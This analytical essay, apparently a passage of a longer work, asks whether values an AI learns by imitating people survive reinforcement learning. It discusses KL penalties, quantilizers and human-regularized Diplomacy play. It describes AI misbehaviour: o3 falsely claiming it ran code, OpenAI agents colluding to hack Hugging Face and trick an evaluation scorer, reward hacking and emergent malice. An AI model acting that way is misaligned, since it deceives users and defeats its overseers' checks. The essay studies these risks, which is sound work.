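Even if only optimization for results can take a system far beyond human ability, we need another premise to conclude that imitated values won't govern its new abilities. A medical student, for example, learns surgery largely by practicing and seeing the results, and she doesn't usually become less honest in the process. The premise could be true in at least three ways, each needing different evidence.

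**Training could overwrite the values.** *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, also by Byrnes, describes how this could happen in a future system modeled on the brain. Continued training makes the system's motives predict reward more and more accurately, until they also fit errors in the reward. If human approval is part of the reward, the system might learn to get approval by force.

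*Against RL*, an essay by Elicit, a company that builds AI research tools, describes another pressure in the same direction. RL needs many examples, and some kinds of feedback are much easier to collect than others. A computer can test millions of programs, but finding out whether people really endorse a decision is slow. RL might therefore teach a system far more about which plans succeed than about what people value.

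To show that RL overwrites values learned by imitation, researchers would need to compare one model at several stages of RL, in situations that the RL didn't cover. They would also need to vary whether the reward conflicts with a particular value, such as honesty. If honesty declined only when lying was rewarded, developers could protect it by choosing rewards better. If it declined even when lying wasn't rewarded, any large amount of RL would threaten it.

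**The new ability could bypass the values.** A model might keep everything it learned about harm and fairness, and express it sincerely in conversation, but not apply it when breaking into a computer or negotiating a price. AlphaGo had something like this division. Human habits influenced which moves its search examined first, but couldn't stop it from playing a winning move.

To detect a bypass, researchers would have to look inside the model while it used the new ability, because its opinions might be the same before and after RL. If they found the internal activity that normally accompanies thoughts about harm, they could increase or suppress it and see whether the model acted differently. If it didn't, the values would be present but have no effect on the task.

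**Human precedent might not settle what the values require of a system with new abilities.** People developed their ideas about privacy when following someone for a week took a detective a week. A system that could infer a person's illnesses, debts and affairs from scraps of public information might care about privacy as much as anyone and still find little guidance in what people have done before.

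*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* argues that people extend their concepts to new situations by doing philosophy, and that AI systems will have to do a lot of it. It predicts that advanced systems will eventually be able to do this, but its larger concern is whether they will be disposed to do it the way people would.

Evidence would have to come from people as well as models. Researchers could describe unfamiliar cases to models with similar values but different training, and see whether the models reach the same conclusions. They could also give people time to think and argue, then ask whether they accept those conclusions. If thoughtful people still disagreed, even perfectly preserved human values wouldn't settle these cases. This problem would arise even for an imitator trained without RL, if it could do enough that was new.

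### Why the imitated character might survive

The main argument for optimism is that RL doesn't start from nothing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out a view that has circulated among researchers for several years. In this view, a base model learns to represent many characters from the text it predicts. Post-training (all the training after the prediction stage) then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and chatbot users are mostly dealing with that character.

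Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, support the view with odd experimental results. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. After being trained to use archaic bird names, another model began to state that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century. In each case, the narrow training seems to have shifted the model toward the kind of character who would behave that way.

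Training on the same code no longer made the model broadly malicious when the user in the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Writing bad code on request suggests an obedient programmer rather than a saboteur.

Evidence from inside the tested models counts against wholesale overwriting. Researchers can break a network's internal activity into features, which are patterns that correspond to recognizable concepts. Marks and colleagues report that methods developed on a base model usually still work after post-training, so the concepts seem to survive. The features for secrecy or sarcasm in human characters are also active in the Assistant, and artificially increasing them makes it secretive or sarcastic. The evidence about a bypass is weaker, because testing for one would require checking the features during the tasks that RL had taught.

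If the Assistant is still a character learned from people, RL may simply give it new skills. The Assistant writes the attempts that RL rewards, and RL can't reinforce something the Assistant never does. This offers some protection, but it weakens as training grows. If the Assistant would take a certain harmful action once in a million attempts, 10,000 attempts have about a 1 percent chance of including it. Ten million attempts will almost certainly include it several times, and if the action earns a high reward, RL will make it more common.

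RL may also change the model little, as the experiment that mixed tokens from a base model and its RL version suggested. Researchers often measure such changes by the KL divergence, which expresses in nats how far one probability distribution is from another. If RL only teaches a model to repeat its own successes in their original proportions, the divergence on a problem is −log p, where p is the original chance of success. Going from a 4 percent success rate to 100 percent would therefore be a change of about 3.2 nats. For the solutions that might confuse Byrnes, which have an original chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the change would be about 230 nats.

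But a small divergence doesn't guarantee that the values are intact. If RL raised the chance of a harmful action from one in a million to one in a hundred and left the relative probabilities of all other actions unchanged, the divergence would be only about 0.08 nats.

A more basic problem with this evidence is that the experiments in which RL changed a model least are often those in which it added the least ability. Byrnes, for instance, cites the work by Yue and colleagues, in which base models caught up with their RL versions, as a sign that language models still get their abilities from imitation. Such experiments are a poor guide to systems that RL has made far more capable than people.

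The surviving character might not be a good one, either. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the opening of a private thought about hiding its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips." They think it extremely unlikely that post-training encouraged this goal. Making paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI takeover, so the model presumably drew on the AI characters in its training data.

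Cohen and Hutter consider a similar danger, in which an imitator comes to play a superintelligent villain. They argue that a human author can't devise a plan that would take over the world, so an imitation of the author can't either. RL could remove this protection by giving the imitator an ability the author lacked.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant accounts for. The network might be like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. Or it might have its own aims and play the Assistant only when that serves them. The experiments described above fit the first possibility well, but those models may have had much less RL than later models will.

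### How much has to carry over?

Preserving the whole human character may matter less than people in this debate suggest. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. The paper responds to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect training to produce strange motives, with fatal results.

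Carlsmith agrees that alien motives would be a serious problem in a system that pursued long-term goals with extreme force. Even human motives could go badly wrong in such a system, through flaws that do little damage in ordinary people. But he denies that developers need to build such a system. He focuses mainly on systems of intermediate ability, which could help with research on making later systems safe.

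On this account, a system might lose much of its human character and remain safe if it reliably followed instructions and refused to seize power. Imitation might help teach that, but so might RL. Another essay in his series, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, considers how to extend good behavior from tests, where failure does little harm, to situations where failure could be a disaster. It argues that this is much easier if the system isn't faking its good behavior in the tests. It also warns that the ways to prevent faking could easily fail, and that a dangerous situation could bring out behavior that the tests didn't.

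Byrnes and Carlsmith are partly talking about different systems. Byrnes means one that invents whole sciences for centuries without help, and such a system might have to optimize very hard over the long term. Carlsmith's argument is most reassuring if people can get what they need from AI before anyone builds such a system.

### What models have done after RL

Evidence from models that have had substantial RL is mixed. Marks and colleagues describe Claude models that express distress when users repeatedly ask for harmful content. They know of nothing in the post-training that would directly reward this, so they attribute it to the imitated character. This is some evidence that values learned by imitation carry over. But developers also deliberately train Claude to be considerate, and the distress may result indirectly from that. Expressing distress is also easier than giving up a reward to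 avoid harm.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and even to have made mistakes copying a number from the screen. It still presented itself as human after a good deal of RL, but in these cases it wasn't honest. The model could have learned this kind of bluffing from people, or RL could have rewarded answers that sounded well tested, and we can't tell which from the false claims alone.

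The most serious case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, when they used an unauthorized message board to organize a break-in that lasted several days. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, much of the activity on the board concerned ways to trick the program that scored the test. After six days of work at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

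There are several possible explanations for why an agent would break into another company to improve its score. The behavior looks very much like the result of RL overwriting the agent's values, but the agents might also have kept ordinary values that had no influence on their technical work. They also had little human precedent to follow, since no person has ever taken an exam alongside a thousand near-copies of themselves. On the persona view, a test that consists of breaking into software could bring out the character of a hacker, and many human hackers would have enjoyed the challenge.

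The investigation could not distinguish between these explanations. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, notes that the agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack. Almost all the data came from July 7 to 13. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, but that period was outside the investigation's scope. Data from that period may be more revealing, because it could show whether training had rewarded the agents for working together in this way. To find out whether RL was responsible, OpenAI could run the same test on earlier versions of the model, from before and during its RL, and see when the attacks begin.

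## Can optimization surpass people while staying tied to human behavior or aims?

Developers can limit how far RL moves a model from the imitator it started as, usually by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's behavior departs from the imitator's. Another approach ties the system to people's aims instead of their behavior. The system works out what people were trying to achieve and pursues it, perhaps by means that nobody has used.

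### A price on departing from the imitator

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyze the usual form of the penalty. The system maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where π₀ is the imitator's policy, r(a) is the reward for action a, and the last factor is the KL divergence between the new policy and the imitator's. The weight β sets how much extra reward justifies moving one nat away from the imitator. The best policy is

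$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute π* into the objective, which then becomes β log Z − β D_KL(π‖π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its best value, zero, when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of events instead of single actions.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the imitator's probabilities as the prior and the reward as evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward, so a model trained to write stories would write one story over and over. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

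In the chess position where 60 percent of players castled, 30 percent pushed a pawn and 10 percent sacrificed a knight, the average scores can serve as rewards:

| β | Castle | Push a pawn | Sacrifice | Average score | Distance from players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 percent | 30 percent | 12 percent | 0.51 | 0.002 nats |
| 0.1 | 32 percent | 20 percent | 48 percent | 0.59 | 0.48 nats |
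| 0.02 | 0.01 percent | 0.01 percent | 99.98 percent | 0.70 | 2.3 nats |

The system plays almost exactly like the players when β is large and nearly always makes their best move when β is small. It never makes a move that none of them made, whatever the value of β, because multiplying a probability of zero by any number still gives zero.

This exclusion is of limited use for language models, because they normally give every possible token at least a tiny probability. Each time a rare action's reward rises by β, its odds relative to other actions grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, so a large enough reward can make it almost certain.

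### Three brilliant moves or one very strange one

AlphaGo estimated that a human would play move 37 about once in 10,000 times. If an imitator assigns an action that probability, a system that always chooses it diverges from the imitator by −log(0.0001), or about 9.2 nats. For an action with a probability of one in a billion, the divergence is about 20.7 nats. The second action is 100,000 times rarer, but the divergence is only 2.25 times as large because it grows with the logarithm of rarity.

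KL divergence measures how unusual behavior is, but not whether it is unusually good or bad. To let a system make three brilliant choices of the first kind in one game, developers have to allow it 27.6 nats. That would also allow a single one-in-a-billion action, with 6.9 nats to spare, and that action might be something no decent person would do.

A penalty has the same weakness as a fixed budget. If β is about 0.11, a one-in-10,000 move becomes as likely as all the alternatives together once its reward is 1 higher than theirs. For a one-in-a-billion trick that tampers with the score, the reward must be 2.25 higher. No trick in a board game can get a higher reward than a win, but in a task with a flawed reward, tampering may well get several times the reward of doing the task as intended.

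Developers could limit each decision separately. A limit of 10 nats per decision would allow every brilliant move and prevent the system from always choosing an action that people would take one time in a billion, though it could still choose that action about half the time. The limit would be even less effective against a plan with many steps. If people would take each of ten steps only one time in ten, they would complete the plan about once in ten billion attempts, yet the system could take every step using only 2.3 of the 10 nats allowed for each.

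### Keeping the best of many tries

A system can also surpass its imitator without further training. It draws n answers from the imitator, scores them, and keeps the best one. Its KL divergence from the imitator is at most

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 100, this comes to 4.6 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. If the imitator's answers are ranked from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale, while the best of n draws has probability density nuⁿ⁻¹ at rank u. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the best-of-n answers gives the formula, which is exact when no two answers tie.

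Drawing 100 answers from an imitator and keeping the highest-scoring one can raise the chance of any particular answer at most a hundredfold. An action with a chance of one in a billion stays below one in ten million, no matter how highly it scores. RL limited to the same divergence from the imitator, 3.6 nats, could raise that action's chance to about 20 percent. Two systems can therefore be equally far from an imitator in nats and offer very different protection against rare disasters.

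The same cap limits what the method can achieve. A hundred draws have only a 1 percent chance of including a particular move that comes up once in 10,000 draws.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed a system with this kind of cap, the "quantilizer", in a 2016 paper. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), explains that a quantilizer ranks actions by how useful they seem, then picks one at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution. The distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it.

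In the chess position, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks from the best 10 percent of human choices, so it always sacrifices the knight. With q = 0.4, it sacrifices the knight a quarter of the time and pushes the pawn otherwise, for an average score of 0.55.

Because a quantilizer throws away everything below the top fraction and scales up the rest, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If c(a) is the harm that an action does, and harm is never negative, then

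$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}[c(a)]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}[c(a)]$$

where Q is the quantilizer's policy. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful, as long as the people being imitated rarely take them. But the guarantee weakens as q shrinks. Suppose a typical person's choice leads to disaster once in a million times:

| q | Rarest human action it can always choose | Highest possible chance of disaster |
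|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.000001 | 1 in a million | No useful limit |

A quantilizer selective enough to always find a one-in-10,000 move might therefore cause a disaster in one choice in a hundred. These figures are upper limits, and the real risk could be much lower if high-scoring actions are no more dangerous than others. The risk approaches the limit when the disastrous actions also score highest, which is the case the guarantee is meant to cover.

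MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave badly in repeated games. The limit applies to each choice separately, so three choices in a row at q = 0.0001 could make a harmful sequence up to a trillion times more likely. A system could choose whole plans instead, but then it would need to sample enough complete plans to find a good one.

Even single decisions take a lot of computing. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on building quantilizers from language models, suggests drawing many samples from a model of human text and returning the best. Picking from the top thousandth takes about a thousand samples, and from the top millionth about a million. The essay concludes that a quantilizer is more powerful than the underlying model only to the extent that it is more dangerous. For example, filtering hard for brilliant biology may produce a person's best idea or the output of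 a deceptive AI that the model is imitating.

A commenter replies that quantilizers were only meant to be safer than a system that maximizes its reward, not safer than an imitator. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested both comparisons on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one task, a single-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its reward measured only how far it leaned forward.

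RL earned high rewards on all three tasks while doing badly at what the designer wanted. For example, the robot leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than RL on every task. They clearly outperformed the plain imitator only with the robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. This is decent evidence that quantilizing avoids some of RL's failures, but weak evidence that it surpasses human demonstrators.

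Carey also proves that the guarantee requires a limit on how much the stated reward can undervalue an action. Suppose half of people's actions have large hidden benefits and half have equally large hidden harms. These cancel out on average, so people's overall record would look harmless, but a quantilizer might select only from the harmful half. Without a limit on hidden benefits or harms, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee.

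### When the imitator is only a good guess

A system may stay close to an imitator without staying close to the person being imitated. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that the KL penalty can fail for this reason. Its co-authors include Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, who also argued that pure imitators are probably safe.

Suppose a bookkeeper would never forge a signature, but her imitator assigns a one-in-a-thousand probability to forging one on each document. This barely raises the imitator's cross-entropy, so it still counts as excellent. An RL system that forges signatures at the same rate is then at zero distance from the imitator but infinite distance from the bookkeeper.

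Cohen and colleagues think that better imitators won't solve the problem, because a careful imitator has to stay uncertain in unfamiliar situations. They study an ideal imitator that assigns a weight to every computable theory of how a person behaves, with shorter theories getting more weight. For each theory, another makes the same predictions until a particular event, then predicts that the person will start maximizing the reward. If the event has never happened, both theories fit the data equally well.

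The rival theory is longer because it must also describe the event and the plan. If the description takes Δ extra bits, the imitator gives the rival at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original theory. An RL system can therefore switch to the plan after the event while diverging from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats. For a thirty-bit description, which is unrealistically short, that limit would be 20.8 nats, about the same as the divergence from taking the one-in-a-billion action.

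A thousand-bit description would add 693 nats to the total distance, but only once. Averaged over a million tokens, that is less than 0.001 nats per token, so developers who look only at the average distance per token could easily miss it. After the switch, the system can follow the plan indefinitely while adding almost no further distance, even if no person in the training data would ever have behaved that way.

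More human data helps little, because simple events that have never occurred remain even as observations accumulate. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

These results concern an ideal imitator that nobody can build, and a neural network might rule out strange theories for reasons the proof doesn't cover. So the team tested part of the argument on a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. One copy played a student and another played a teacher. The team trained the teacher with RL, giving it a higher reward when a small sentiment model scored the student's replies as more positive. They limited the teacher's total distance from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

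The teacher learned to send empty messages. The student usually sent an empty reply, which the sentiment model rated as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Because empty messages use few tokens, the teacher could collect many of these half rewards before the conversation reached its 256-token limit.

The teachers used most of their budget on the first few replies, where the original model still gave silence a low probability. Once the conversation had become silent, the original model also gave silence a high probability, so staying silent used very little of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which let it fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it was silent only part of the time. When the conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, the teachers were silent at least as often.

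GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the 10-nat teacher's in 85 percent of comparisons and above the 20-nat teacher's in 89 percent. Ten nats is enough for a model to always produce something that the imitator produces once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who says, "I didn't want to bother you."

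The experiment supports the claim that RL can easily switch an imitator to a simple pattern that people wouldn't follow. It doesn't show that such patterns tend to be dangerous. It also doesn't show that maximizing reward is a simple pattern that an imitator will fail to rule out, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to reward maximization. The experiment involved only a few training runs on one artificial task.

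### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues don't recommend replacing the KL divergence with another measure of distance. They consider total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved. A limit of 1 percent on this measure would let a system give a 1 percent chance to a disastrous action that a perfect imitator would never take. A limit on the KL divergence would at least rule that action out.

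They propose changing the imitator instead. It would keep every theory of the person that is still reasonably plausible and assign each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. If three theories assign an action probabilities of 5 percent, 1 percent and zero, the imitator assigns it zero. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help.

If the true theory is on the list, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A system close to the imitator must then be at least as close to the person, which fixes the problem in the bookkeeper example. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". An earlier proof shows that the imitator will need less and less help over time.

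Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. An obvious approach is to train several models and use the lowest probability any of them assigns, but models trained on the same data may share a mistake. The method could also block good ideas, because it allows a move only if every plausible theory gives that move some chance. The team expects "decently-superhuman performance" from such a system but doesn't claim it could reach the highest levels of ability.

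### Diplomacy, where it helps to understand people

The clearest success for a system tied to human behavior comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. Players reveal their orders at the same time and can use their units to support another player's moves. They need allies to do well, although only one player can win outright. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they can show their intentions only through their moves.

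An early program, DipNet, learned from more than 150,000 human games and then practiced by self-play. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reports that it beat programs with hand-written rules both before and after self-play. But self-play made it better against other self-play programs and worse against programs that imitated people. A later program, DORA, trained without human games and became superhuman in a two-player version. In the full game, it did well with copies of itself and badly with others.

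A game with seven players can have many workable customs about whom to trust and when to help. Copies of a program that play each other can settle on a custom that no person follows.

For their program Diplodocus, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept self-play but tied every simulated player to an imitator of human players. Each player i maximizes

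$$u_i(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

where u is the expected score, τ is the imitator's policy, and λ plays the same role as β above. On each turn, the program repeatedly adjusts all seven players' strategies in response to one another. It draws each player's λ from a range, so some simulated players act much like people in the data and others pursue points more freely.

Diplodocus chooses its own moves with a very small λ, usually 0.0001. Once the calculation has settled, raising a move's expected score by one percentage point makes it e¹⁰⁰ times more likely relative to the alternatives, compared with only 1.1 times at λ = 0.1. The penalty therefore barely limits its final choice of moves. Human play probably influences Diplodocus mostly through its expectations of other players and through the network that suggests up to 30 moves to consider, which was also trained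 in these human-like games.

The team tested four programs in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people. The people knew that one player was a program, but not which one, and the team paid them by the hour to give them less reason to collude. An average player would score one-seventh of the points, or about 14 percent.

| Player | Rank among the 43 with at least 5 games | Average score |
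|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27 percent |
| Best-ranked person | 2 | 25 percent |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26 percent |
| BRBot | 6 | 23 percent |
| DORA | 32 | 13 percent |

During training, the simulated players in the "High" version of Diplodocus stayed closer to human play than those in the other version. BRBot learned the best response to players who purely imitate people. Each program played 50 games, which leaves a standard error of about 4 percentage points for the top three programs. A contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 games early. Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger.

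Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, and also picked a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

In this game, at least, early imitation was not enough to keep a program human-like. One program started from the same kind of human training as Diplodocus but then practiced by self-play with nothing tying it to human play. It got worse at predicting human moves as training went on, whereas Diplodocus-High stayed good at it while becoming much stronger. In games among programs, the self-play program scored 15 percent, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29 and 28 percent.

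Staying close to human play helped Diplodocus win because it was playing with people. A program gains much less from human customs when it is proving theorems or designing a chip, so a penalty for departing from them would more often reduce its performance. The tournament also didn't test whether the program had good values. Diplomacy rewards well-timed betrayal, and a program that learns how people play the game learns to betray other players.

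### Inferring what people were trying to do

Inverse reinforcement learning ties a system to what people want instead of what they do. It looks for a reward that would explain people's behavior, and the system can then maximize that reward. For example, if a hiker keeps taking wrong paths and turning back, an exact imitator repeats these detours, while a system that works out where the hiker is going can take the shortest route.

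A common version assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always. If their choices follow the formula for KL-penalized RL, starting from equal probabilities, then the rewards can be read off from the frequencies:

$$r(a)=\beta\log p(a)+\text{constant}$$

Here p(a) is how often people choose action a. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) explains how closely the two methods are related. One solves for the policy and the other for the reward.

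Applied to the chess position alone, this formula gives castling the highest reward because players chose it most often. A system that maximized this reward would always castle, like a low-temperature imitator. To do better, it has to find an aim that explains choices across many positions. A desire to win explains why players defend threatened pieces, give up material for an attack and resign when they are hopelessly behind. A system that maximized its chance of winning would discover the knight sacrifice.

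Ranking demonstrations can make the demonstrator's aim easier to infer. In 2019, Daniel Brown and colleagues published T-REX, a method that learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It fits a reward function that gives higher totals to better demonstrations, and an RL system then maximizes that reward. Brown and colleagues reported scores more than twice the best demonstration's on several Atari games and simulated robot tasks.

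If three robot runs cover 2, 4 and 6 meters, and people rank the longest run best, a reward learned from that ranking might increase with distance. RL could then search for a way to cover 20 meters, which no demonstration had achieved. Rankings contain information about which direction is better, which a set of equally good demonstrations lacks.

More recent work often adds exploration. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines three rewards. The first is for behavior that a second network can't distinguish from the expert's. The second is for trying actions whose results are still uncertain, which helps the system learn faster. The third, a curiosity reward, is for reaching situations where a model trained on the demonstrations is bad at predicting what happens next.

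Without the curiosity reward, the system in their setup could at best match the expert. With it, the system outperformed its experts on some Atari games and simulated robot tasks, using fewer demonstrations than earlier methods. Curiosity rewards novelty, which happens to go along with progress in many games, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from a better understanding of what the expert wanted. In a hospital or a power plant, the most novel situations are often the ones people have worked hardest to avoid. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such methods may optimize an aim that the demonstrations don't imply.

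### Why a small error in the aim gets larger

Several aims usually fit the same demonstrations. In the robot example, the runs that went farther might also have leaned farther forward. A reward for leaning would then explain the ranking just as well as a reward for distance would. Both rewards would rank every recorded run the same way, but they would diverge completely once RL found that falling over produces the most lean, as it did in Carey's experiment.

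Optimization makes such errors worse because it selects for them. Suppose each possible plan has a true value and an error in its inferred value. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest inferred value will tend to have both a high true value and a large positive error. On average, that plan is overrated by about 1.8 when chosen from 100 plans and by about 2.7 when chosen from 10,000.

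In this example, the true value of the winning plan rises by the same amount as the error, so searching harder still helps. If a few plans have enormous errors, the search will find those instead, and the winner may be no better than a plan picked at random. It may be much worse if the features that make a plan score too highly under the inferred aim are also harmful.

In 2023 experiments, Leo Gao and colleagues treated one reward model as the true reward and trained simpler ones to approximate it. According to Cohen and colleagues, optimizing the approximation first raised the true reward and then lowered it, roughly following an upside-down parabola as the distance from the starting model grew.

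This suggests using both ties, with a KL penalty to keep the system near the behavior from which it inferred the aim. Developers do something similar when they train chatbots on human preferences. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cautions that the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the system has moved the same distance from its starting point. It cites a finding that, at a given distance, systems trained with the penalty scored higher on the approximate reward but no higher on the true one.

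A more cautious system could keep every aim that fits the demonstrations and choose only plans that do reasonably well on all of them. The robot would then not fall over, because falling is bad for distance even though it is good for leaning. But if those aims don't include what people wanted, a plan that satisfies all of them could still be a disaster.
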